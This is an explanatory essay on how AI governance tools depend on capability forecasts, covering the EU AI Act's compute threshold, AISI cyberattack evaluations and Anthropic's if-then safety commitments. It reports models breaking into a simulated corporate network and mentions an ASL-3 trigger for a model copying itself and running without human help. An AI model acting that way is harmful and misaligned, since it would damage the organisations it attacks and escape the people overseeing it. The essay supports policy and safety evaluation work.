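# Which AI governance tools depend on predictable capability growth

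## What a governance tool has to know in advance

AI governance is the set of laws, company policies and official practices that determine which artificial intelligence systems people may build, release and use, and on what conditions. Much of the recent debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day, such as those that run ChatGPT and Claude. A developer trains such a model on very large amounts of data and learns much of what it can do only afterwards, from tests and from what users manage to do with it. A *capability* is something an AI system can do, such as writing a passable essay or finding and exploiting a flaw in a bank's software. Regulators care about dangerous capabilities, and they often have to decide what to do about them before any system has them.

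A decision of that kind depends on a forecast. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, describes the problem this creates for governments as an "evidence dilemma", a term borrowed from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A government that acts early may entrench a weak or badly aimed measure, but people may be harmed while it waits for better evidence. Some governance tools need a good forecast more than others, and the difference matters most when a capability arrives earlier or later than anyone expected.

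### The tools and when they act

AI, like road traffic, is subject to two kinds of rules, which lawyers distinguish by their timing. An *ex ante* rule, such as the requirement to hold a driving licence, applies before an activity or before the harm it might cause. An *ex post* rule applies afterwards, as when a careless driver pays damages or a carmaker recalls faulty brakes.

Pre-training approval, the earliest tool in a model's life, is a licence that a developer would need before starting a large training run. The model does not exist yet, so the authority has to judge it by what goes into it. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties or presumptions apply to a model. The European Union has set one at 10^25 FLOP, though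 compute has become a less reliable guide to capability as developers have found other ways to improve their models. An if-then commitment is based directly on capability. The developer promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability, and to delay if they are not.

Once the model exists, people can examine it. In an evaluation, testers at the company or at a public body test what it can do, preferably before release. In a staged release, the developer opens the model to successively larger groups of users and decides between stages whether to continue. Monitoring, incident reporting and rollback come later. Monitoring means watching how the model behaves in use. Incident reporting means notifying an authority or the public that a system caused or nearly caused harm. In a rollback, the developer withdraws a model or an update, or returns users to an earlier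 version.

In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend tools from both ends of this sequence. They consider thresholds necessary, though often imperfect. They also want a system for reporting adverse events, because they think even a perfectly designed safety policy will let some serious harm through.

We can compare the tools by when each one takes effect, what its users must know at that moment, and what happens if they are wrong.

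If a law requires a licence for every training run above a given size, the licensing authority has to act before the model exists. It must therefore assume that the size threshold separates runs that produce dangerous models from runs that don't. If that assumption is wrong, the law may cover harmless systems (over-inclusion), whose developers then pay for compliance that protects nobody. It may also miss dangerous systems (under-inclusion), leaving the public unprotected without knowing it. If the law only requires developers to report serious incidents, the authority can know very little about next year's models and still receive a useful report, provided that somebody defined "incident" broadly enough to cover what happened. But this approach assumes that society will be able to recover and learn from the first serious incident.

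### Four things one might predict

People who call AI progress predictable or unpredictable may mean any of four things. The first is the general rate of progress, or how fast models improve on average across many tasks. The second is when a given capability will arrive, such as the month when a model can first break into a well-defended company network without human help. The third is the harm the capability does once it exists, which depends on who can use it, for what, and against whom. The fourth is the time needed to respond, which can't be longer than the lead time, the interval between a warning and the moment when a safeguard must work.

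Governance decisions depend on different predictions about capability growth, and a forecaster can be right about one and badly wrong about the others. Legislators who fix a threshold for several years rely on a prediction of the general rate. A company that has promised to have safeguards ready when a capability appears needs a rough date for it, so that it starts building them early enough. A regulator who waits for incident reports assumes that the early harms will be bearable and that there will be time to react to them.

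### A steady rate and unsteady arrivals

The most convenient series for the general rate of capability growth comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. A single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) is of little use once the best models get nearly everything right, so Epoch combines each model's results on at least four benchmarks, out of more than three dozen, into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, of June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, of August 2025, at 150. Epoch reports that the best score has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024. Another Epoch estimate, which starts in April 2024, is about 15 points a year.

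That trend is regular enough to be useful. Adding 14 or 15 points a year to GPT-5's score gives 165 or 166 for early September 2026. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Lee reports a score of 166 for it in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. The match slightly overstates the method's accuracy, because the 14-point figure is based on data that run into August 2026, but a planner who had used the trend would not have been far off.

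The pace has changed before, however. Epoch AI puts it at about 8 points a year before April 2024, roughly half of what followed. It also finds a 40% acceleration in October 2024 in the results of METR, an evaluation organisation that measures how long a task AI models can complete. Someone who in April 2024 extended the older pace from GPT-4 Turbo's score of 128 would have expected the frontier to be near 147 in September 2026. OpenAI's o3 reached 147 in April 2025, more than sixteen months early. The present pace could also change. The OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030, as Xavier reports them, range from a plateau to further acceleration, and the OECD considers the evidence too thin to exclude any of them.

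Arrival dates are much less orderly. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and GPT-6 Astra eight weeks later. The two models are four points apart on Epoch's index, a gap that matches a little over three months of progress on the trend, and the uncertainty around a single score is several points. Their results in cyberattack tests differ much more. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers two of these tests. In FrontierCyber, models attack real software and hardware, and in CyScenarioBench, they have to carry out an attack from planning to completion. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that evaluates advanced models, ran a third test on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Mathur reports the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

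| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 162 | 166 | Lee |
| FrontierCyber, easy tasks | 14% | 63% | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber, medium tasks | 15% | 30% | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber, hard tasks | 17% | 39% | Irregular |
| FrontierCyber, elite tasks | none | none | Irregular |
| CyScenarioBench, average success | 27% | 59% | Irregular |
| Zero Energy, completed runs solved | none | 11 of 11 | Mathur |

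No one could have predicted from the index figures alone which of these rows was about to change, or by how much. Sol even did slightly better on FrontierCyber's hard tasks than on its easy ones, so the designers' labels did not reliably show which tasks would be difficult for a model.

Zero Energy is the more instructive case because the people who misjudged when a model would solve it were specialists in measuring this capability. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small and weakly defended network built by the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI expected further progress and built harder tests. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AISI staff spent five months designing, building and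 securing it, and a model solved it the first time they used it, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test to last "much longer", according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, which cites the Guardian. The British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said nobody had expected a model to pass before 2027, according to Metro Libre's *Dos modelos de OpenAI superan exigente prueba de seguridad informática*. AISI published the result on 1 December, three months after OpenAI introduced the earlier of the two successful models.

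The forecast was perhaps a little less wrong than it looks. A setup error gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended, though no login credentials, as Mathur notes. This made the network easier to break into than its designers had planned.

Scores have jumped outside cyberattack too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a model has to work out the rules and the goal for itself (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*). When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Less than six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Over the same months, the best score on Epoch's index rose from 159 to 166.

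The 62.7% figure comes from the foundation's standard harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes a harness as the software around a model that sets which tools it can use and what information it keeps between requests. The same Astra model scored 99.9% with a different harness that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. This is awkward for a regulator because a model's capability can change after training even if the model itself doesn't.

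Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, according to Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2*. The new model improved on Fable 5.1 by very different amounts in two skills. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's own figures, which show the score for controlling a simulated two-armed robot rising from 27.6% to 64.9% and the score on a software engineering benchmark rising from 56.3% to 69.9%.

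Uneven capabilities also mean that a model can do worse at some tasks than its overall score suggests. GPT-6 Astra leads Epoch's index and scored a record 170 in mathematics, but its 164 in software engineering is below the 167 of Fable 5.1, which Lee places two points lower overall. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the index. Someone judging by the index would have overestimated the models' readiness for office work and underestimated their skill at breaking into networks.

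### From capability to harm, and the time to respond

Knowing that AI has a capability is not enough to predict how much harm it will do. AISI ran its test with the models' cyber safeguards switched off and no security team watching the network. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. He also pointed out, in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. The same test result is therefore consistent with quite different estimates of damage, and choosing between them requires facts about attackers and victims that model evaluations do not provide.

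The time available to respond can shrink even when capabilities grow predictably. A developer can restrict who uses a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. One rough measure of lead time is therefore how long open-weight models take to match the best closed ones. On cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute (AISI) found recent open models 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. This lag shrank while Epoch's index stayed on its trend line. Counting from GPT-6 Astra's introduction, a lag of 4 to 7 months would end between January and April 2027, and Fakti reports that AISI thinks comparable open-weight models may appear in 2027. AISI needed five months to build a single test, which would use up most of such an interval. The NCSC now asks organisations to deal with vulnerabilities within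 hours rather than days.

### A hypothesis about the tools

These distinctions suggest that tools applied before a system is built or released depend on predictable capability growth, because the people applying them have only a forecast to go on. Tools that respond to what a system has done can still work when capabilities grow unpredictably, because people make decisions after seeing the evidence. If that is right, an unexpected jump in capability should undermine licences and compute thresholds most, and incident reporting and rollback least.

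The division is a hypothesis, and there are reasons to doubt that it is complete. An evaluation measures what a finished model does, but AISI had to guess months ahead which test would still be hard. Incident reporting doesn't require a forecast of the next model, but it assumes a certain scale of harm and enough time to act on the report. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to use both kinds of evidence, combining prediction, modelling and simulation with observed harm.

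Xavier proposes that public bodies build arrangements that remain usable whether progress slows, continues or accelerates. Triggers agreed in advance would tighten controls when certain capabilities or patterns of incidents appear. He acknowledges that nobody has tested his framework empirically. Rules and promises already in force offer a better check, because enough time has passed for some of the forecasts behind them to turn out wrong.

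## The EU's training-compute threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known law that uses a compute threshold, and it has been around long enough to show how well such a threshold holds up over time. Negotiators agreed on the text in December 2023. The chapter on general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and enforcement began a year later, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

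The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Every company that offers one in the EU must document how it trained the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training material. Companies have heavier duties for models "with systemic risk", and Article 51 defines which models these are.

### How Article 51 works

A model falls into the systemic-risk group if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Testing for this directly would require examining each model with benchmarks and other technical tools, so Article 51, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission, the EU's executive, then doesn't have to show that the model has them.

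The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Companies plan such expensive runs in detail, so the duty can arise before training begins. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that a developer would usually be sure of crossing the threshold about one to three weeks before the final training run. They wrote the study as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, and it does not represent the Commission's position. Before training, the developer can describe the computing cluster, the planned duration and the basic design, but it can say little about risk because the model doesn't exist yet. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend further notices when training ends and when the model is final.

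A developer can try to rebut the presumption by showing that its model poses no systemic risk despite its training compute. This has the same timing problem, because before training the developer can do little more than point to existing models with a similar design or function.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. It must find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above the threshold, using criteria that include benchmark results and market reach. Designation can cover a dangerous model that the threshold misses, but only if someone notices the model first. Article 51 thus combines a compute threshold that relies on a forecast with a designation power that relies on evidence about a particular model.

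Once a model is in the group, its developer must evaluate it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model with adequate cybersecurity. The Commission can demand information, impose fines and, as a last resort, have a model withdrawn. Developers don't yet have an official technical standard for meeting these duties. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission had not requested one as of October 2026 and instead refers companies to a code of practice.

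Finally, the Commission can change the figure through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that doesn't require reopening the whole law. Article 51 gives better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so, but it sets no timetable. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the article also has no formula for automatic adjustment, so the Commission has to decide whether the figure is out of date and what should replace it.

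### Why compute, and how to estimate it

Legislators who want to act before a model's release have few things to measure. Developers can estimate training compute while planning a run and calculate it more exactly afterwards. Outsiders can check the result, at least in principle, without seeing the model's inner workings. Compute also rises with spending, so a high threshold mostly spares small companies and universities. The most important reason for using compute is that more of it has generally produced better models. Erben and colleagues consider it an imperfect proxy, but the best one available before deployment.

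The usual estimate needs only two numbers. The first is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model. The second is the number of tokens, the short pieces of text on which the developer trains it. Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. This gives

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens.

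Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens takes 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which is well above it. At 15 trillion tokens, the presumption begins to apply at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross the threshold if its developer trained it on 24 trillion tokens.

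The larger example corresponds to Llama 3.1 405B, and Meta published enough detail about that model to check the simple formula. Erben and colleagues report that a fuller calculation, which accounts for the long texts used in part of the training, gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations. The simple formula gives a figure about 6% lower. For models that activate only some of their parameters for each token, the formula counts only the active ones.

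One can also estimate training compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the training time and the share of peak speed they achieve. Meta used 16,384 chips with a peak of roughly 10^15 operations a second each. If they achieved 40% of that, which is typical, they would need about 67 days to perform 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is a plausible length for a large training run, so the two methods are consistent here.

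But the estimates can differ by a factor of two when outsiders have to guess some of the inputs. An error of that size wouldn't change the legal position of the 405-billion-parameter model, but doubling the estimate for the 70-billion-parameter model would put it at 1.26 × 10^25 operations, above the threshold.

It is also somewhat unclear which operations to count. The Act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and its recitals (the explanatory text before the articles) include the generation of synthetic data, which is training text written by another model. Erben and colleagues would prefer to exclude synthetic data, because a developer can reuse it for many models and an auditor can hardly tell which model produced it. They would also ignore failed experiments and count only the final run. If a company combined ten models of 10^25 operations each, they would by default count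 only the largest, though they admit that a developer could exploit this rule to hide compute.

Companies report their own training compute. According to Ansari, no jurisdiction has set up an independent technical check on these figures. The Commission could compare estimates from several methods and ask for the underlying documents, but a determined developer could supply a consistent set of false numbers. Records from cloud companies would be better evidence. But about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the Commission would need other governments' help, or the companies' consent, to get many of them.

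### More models over a fixed line

The threshold was close to the frontier when the EU chose it in 2023. The largest model of that year, Google's Gemini Ultra, used about 5 × 10^25 operations, according to data in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025). Using Epoch AI's database, the paper reports that by April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had passed 10^25 and two had passed 10^26.

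More recent press counts are hard to reconcile. In April 2026, Tech Jack Solutions, a technology company's blog, attributed a count of 12 to Epoch, and a month later its *Epoch AI May 7 Data* gave a count of more than 30. The number of models above the threshold can hardly have fallen from 30 to 12 in a year and then more than doubled in a month. The lower figure probably comes from a narrower way of counting, which leaves 30 as a reasonable minimum. These counts matter because developers don't have to publish their training compute, but a regulator can't easily plan its work on them.

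Kumar and Manning forecast the count to the end of 2028. They project the total compute available for AI, with a median growth of 4.1 times a year, and assume that 30 to 40% of it goes into training models for release. They then divide this training compute among large and small models in the same proportions as from 2017 to 2023. The results depend strongly on how one defines the threshold.

| Threshold | What the forecast counts | Median | 90% interval |
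|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | All models by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | All models by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run so far | New models each year, 2025–2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The first two rows show absolute thresholds, and the number of models that cross them grows faster every year. The last row shows a relative threshold, which rises with the largest training run, so the number of models that cross it each year stays nearly constant.

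These figures aren't forecasts of how many models the EU will supervise, because some developers will never offer their models in Europe and the Act may not cover models that were already on the market before August 2025. But a company that substantially modifies someone else's model may acquire duties of its own. Epoch's database includes only notable models, which probably makes the medians too low. The growth rate is also partly a judgement, because Kumar and Manning gave a detailed projection of 3.4 times a year triple the weight of the historical rate of 6.3. The uncertainty can also be wide, as in Erben and colleagues' own forecast, where the bounds for dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 models to 2,007.

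The number of models covered matters because people have to examine them. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. That is roughly one person per model for 30 models, but with 165 models and no new staff, each person would have between four and five, including some that were long past being advanced. Covering such models burdens developers and also takes evaluators away from the dangerous ones.

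The training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, a pace at which the largest run grows tenfold in about a year and a half. Anyone could have worked out in 2023 that a fixed threshold would soon be behind the frontier. Because this growth was predictable, the EU could have written a schedule of increases into the law, but it left the adjustment to a later decision.

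### The same capability with less compute

Better algorithms and training data, by contrast, reduce the compute needed for a given capability, so a model that once had to exceed the threshold can later stay below it. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from the performance of 231 language models, that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. This is equivalent to a 2.8-fold reduction per year, with an interval of about 1.8 to 5.3.

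Small differences in the yearly rate lead to large differences in required compute after a few years. The table shows how much compute a developer would need in later years for a capability that initially takes exactly 10^25 operations. The highest rate, 6, is slightly outside Ho and colleagues' interval and is included as a fast case.

| Yearly efficiency gain | After one year | After two years | After three years |
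|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 5.6 × 10^24 | 3.1 × 10^24 | 1.7 × 10^24 |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.1 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| 6 times | 1.7 × 10^24 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^22 |

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, a developer could reproduce the capability after three years with the compute needed to train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 9 trillion tokens. If it falls by a factor of six each year, the developer would need only an eighth of that. To keep the threshold at the same capability, the regulator would have to know which row applies, and the highest and lowest rows differ by a factor of about 37 in the third year.

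Even a precise rate might be the wrong one. Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, and the compute needed for other tasks, such as breaking into a network, may not fall at the same pace. Erben and colleagues write that experiments to measure efficiency in the largest models are prohibitively expensive and that breakthroughs tend to come suddenly.

A threshold meant to cover only the most advanced models has to rise as the largest training runs grow, while one meant to cover every model that can do what a 10^25 model could do in 2023 has to fall as training becomes more efficient. Fourfold annual growth in training compute would have raised the first threshold to 6.4 × 10^26 by December 2026, and threefold annual efficiency gains would have lowered the second to 3.7 × 10^23. These differ by a factor of more than 1,700, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes.

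The Act's wording favours the frontier reading, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But a dangerous capability doesn't become harmless when better models appear. If society adapts, for example by using newer AI to fix the weaknesses that an older model could exploit, there is less reason to keep regulating the older capability. Regulators would then also have to forecast whether society will adapt quickly enough.

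### Capability that training compute does not measure

If only pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns to predict text, were improving, the Commission could manage by revising the threshold from time to time. Epoch AI estimates, in an article written with Google DeepMind staff, that pre-training took 90 to 99% of all training compute when the EU drafted the Act. Developers have since found other ways to make models more capable, and these raise capability much more than they raise the official compute count.

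Reasoning training is the clearest case. After pre-training, the developer rewards the model for solving problems correctly, and the model learns to work through many intermediate steps before it answers. Epoch compares two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and o1-high, a version of o1 set to reason for longer. The score rises from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark. Epoch thinks that the additional training probably took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, and that spending the same compute on more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

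This comparison comes from an early stage of reasoning models and has some weaknesses. OpenAI has not confirmed that o1 started from GPT-4o, so the compute share is an informed guess. Part of the gain also comes from letting o1 think for longer when it answers, which isn't training. In a second example, the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition rose from 10% to 71% during reasoning training that used about a fifth as much compute as pre-training. In both cases, the total number of operations counted toward the threshold would rise modestly, while capability changed a great deal.

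Distillation is another gap. A developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a large "teacher", and the student acquires much of the teacher's ability with relatively little compute. In an early demonstration, DistilBERT kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. Compute rules usually leave the teacher's training out of the student's total. A regulator would therefore see two unrelated models, although the student may have gotten most of its ability from the teacher.

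Synthetic data raises a similar problem. GPT-4o, a stronger model than Microsoft's phi-4, generated synthetic data for phi-4's training, using about a quarter as much compute as phi-4's pre-training. The Act does mention synthetic data, but adding these operations to phi-4's total would not measure how much phi-4 gained from GPT-4o's abilities, because an operation counts the same whether it helps produce an excellent explanation or a poor one.

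The threshold also leaves out inference compute, the operations a model uses when it answers a question or carries out a task. A user can let a model think for longer, have it try a problem many times and keep the best attempt, or connect it to a web browser and programming tools. None of this changes the training total. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined the EU threshold, the revoked American reporting order and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none of them imposes a duty that depends on inference compute. He suggests that a capability that would normally take 10^26 training operations might take only 10^24 if the model does more work at the time of use. These figures are illustrative, not measured, but there is little dispute that more inference compute can make up for less training. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored very differently on ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses,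 although its training total was the same.

Erben and colleagues note that training compute correlates with average performance over many tasks but does not reliably predict performance on any individual task. The uneven cyberattack results of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are consistent with this. A training-compute threshold is therefore of little help to a legislator who worries about one dangerous skill.

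### Compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this but give the threshold a more limited role. In 2024 Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued that regulators should use training compute as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, and other evidence to decide what precautions to require. In the Joint Research Centre study, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, propose using the threshold to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models for scrutiny, not to track a fixed level of capability over time.

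The filter assumes only that the most dangerous new models are usually among those trained with the most compute. This is a much weaker claim than the one behind a licence, because it doesn't require 10^25 operations, or any other number, to correspond to a particular danger. Epoch AI also expects frontier capabilities to keep appearing in the models trained with the most compute, and thinks the metric should be used to choose which models to examine. The assumption is reasonable for the first model to acquire a capability, but much less reliable for the cheaper models that follow, which may be small, distilled and available for anyone to download.

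Erben and colleagues recognize that problem but would not normally lower the threshold to solve it, since this would bring in many old models. They would leave the spread of older capabilities to other rules and use the Commission's power of designation for exceptional models below the threshold. They also say that compute thresholds would become useless for preventive governance if developers stopped building larger base models and made large gains from additional training that used little compute, because capability could then advance while total compute barely increased. In 2025 they saw no sign that this was happening, but noted that reasoning training had already taken about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek's R1, and that they would not have foreseen such a shift a year earlier.

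Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 for now, the figure that California uses. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens would then need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach the threshold, and Llama 3.1 405B would fall below it. Fewer models would be covered at first, but Kumar and Manning's median forecast is 81 models above 10^26 by the end of 2028, so a single increase would postpone the problem by a few years at most. They therefore also recommend reviewing the threshold twice a year and having a permanent staff to track the relationship between compute and capability.

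A relative threshold would avoid repeated legislation. The law could, for example, cover every model within a factor of ten of the largest known training run, which is the definition behind Kumar and Manning's 14 to 16 models a year. Errors in forecasting compute growth would matter less because the threshold would move with the frontier. But a developer planning a run couldn't be sure of its legal position, because a competitor's larger run might raise the threshold in the meantime. A leading company could also influence the threshold by choosing what to disclose and when. And a relative threshold would make under-inclusion worse, since it would rise while efficiency gains reduced the compute needed for a given capability.

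The rules could also apply to companies based on their size or spending, rather than the compute used to train any single model. Assessing that alternative and the consequences of a misplaced threshold requires a comparison with other governance tools.

### The dispute over updating the figure

In July 2025, before the rules applied, France and Germany were asking for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, also supported a revision. The Commission planned to brief the member states on 18 September and wanted to keep the matter separate from its wider effort to simplify EU digital law.

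The governments and the experts wanted a change for different reasons. A government that hopes to relieve its national AI companies would welcome any increase that leaves their models below the threshold. Erben and colleagues want a higher threshold so that a small staff can examine the most advanced models properly. Both aims favor raising the threshold, at least for now, but neither addresses capabilities that come to require less training compute.

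In February 2026 the Commission counted a review of the compute threshold among its priorities for the year, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). It gave low priority to the criteria for systemic risk, which would help it judge models by something other than compute. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reports that by April the Commission had still not committed to a new figure, although experts and EU governments had urged an update and tens of models were likely to cross the threshold in the coming months.

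Amendments to the AI Act that entered into force on 27 July gave companies more time to meet the rules for high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes certain safety components. The amendments did not suspend or postpone the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Enforcement of those duties began on 2 August. In September, Ansari still listed 10^25 as the threshold in force.

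The delay makes planning harder for companies, even if the Commission eventually chooses a better number. Training a frontier model takes roughly two to six months, and preparation can begin up to a year earlier. A company planning a run for 2027 has to work with a figure from 2023 that the Commission might replace before the model is finished.

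## Anthropic's if-then commitments and their safety buffer, 2023 to 2026

An if-then commitment ties a company's duties to what its models can do, so the company doesn't have to guess next year's compute threshold. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Holden Karnofsky gave the example of a model that can walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction. A developer with such a model must make sure that consumers can't easily get this help from it, and must delay the model until that safeguard is ready.

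People who disagree about the pace of AI can accept the same if-then commitment, because someone who doubts that a dangerous model will ever exist gives up little by promising to be careful with one, apart from the cost of testing. But the developer has to detect the capability before it becomes dangerous, and safeguards can take months to build, so it still has to predict how far its models will advance in the meantime. Anthropic was the first to publish a policy of this kind, and the first version put numbers on that prediction.

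### What Anthropic promised in 2023

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI safety levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A program that only plays chess is ASL-1. Anthropic placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models with early signs of dangerous capabilities that are still too unreliable to be useful in practice. A model reaches ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it shows early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. Anthropic's examples of catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

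Each level required stricter safeguards. Before training an ASL-3 model, Anthropic would have to protect its weights (the trained parameters) well enough that criminals were unlikely to steal them and even a state would find the theft expensive. Before Anthropic could deploy the model, leading experts would have to try and fail to get its help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic thought it was too early to define ASL-4, but promised to do so before it first trained an ASL-3 model.

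Under its testing procedure, Anthropic would test for the next level's capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run. It would also test every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, so a training method that is twice as efficient counts as twice the compute. Anthropic designed the tests to trigger early and aimed for a safety buffer of 6x, meaning that a model that had just triggered a test would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

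If a test triggered before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training and study the model. If the test proved too cautious, Anthropic could write a better one and then resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the security measures were in place. If the model had passed that level, Anthropic would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

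### How much time the buffer buys

Suppose that a test triggers at one unit of effective compute and that danger begins at six. In the worst case, Anthropic tests a model just below one unit and finds nothing. Under the fourfold rule, the next test comes at almost four units. Only the growth from four to six units, a factor of 1.5, is left for confirming the result and building safeguards. If training continues during that time, the buffer has to satisfy

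buffer ≥ test interval × (growth per year)^(years needed for safeguards).

The buffer has to last at least as long as the interval between tests plus the time needed for safeguards. If effective compute grows by a factor of g each year, it takes 12 × ln(k) / ln(g) months to grow by a factor of k.

The table does this calculation for three growth rates. The 15x annual rate combines fivefold growth in training compute with threefold gains in efficiency, and the 30x rate is double that. The last row uses the 35x that Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) gives as a rough average for 2018 to early 2024. Anthropic multiplied 4.2 for training compute by 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after training. The factor of 3 is an informal estimate.

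| Growth per year | Time to grow 4x | Time to grow 6x | Left after a test at 4x | Left after a test at three months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15x | 6.1 months | 7.9 months | 1.8 months | 4.9 months |
| 30x | 4.9 months | 6.3 months | 1.4 months | 3.3 months |
| 35x | 4.7 months | 6.0 months | 1.4 months | 3.0 months |

The last column shows why the three-month rule mattered. With smooth growth, it would always have applied before the fourfold rule, unless effective compute was growing more than 256-fold a year.

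Misjudging the growth rate matters less here than misjudging how long safeguards take to build. Doubling the rate from 15x to 30x a year shortens the time left after a test at 4x by only a fifth. But if safeguards take six months to build, a developer that tests at every fourfold increase needs a buffer of about 15x at the lower rate and 22x at the higher one. The developer's most important forecast may therefore be how long its own engineers will need.

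Anthropic relied on the pause to provide the time for this work that the 6x buffer didn't cover. It made the buffer larger than the test interval so that training could safely continue during the evaluations. A developer that pauses training also stops its own model from improving, so its buffer has to cover only the test interval and the testing itself. If the developer doesn't intend to pause, the buffer has to cover the whole period, so dropping the promise to pause makes a policy more dependent on forecasts, even if every test stays the same.

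### What the calculation leaves out

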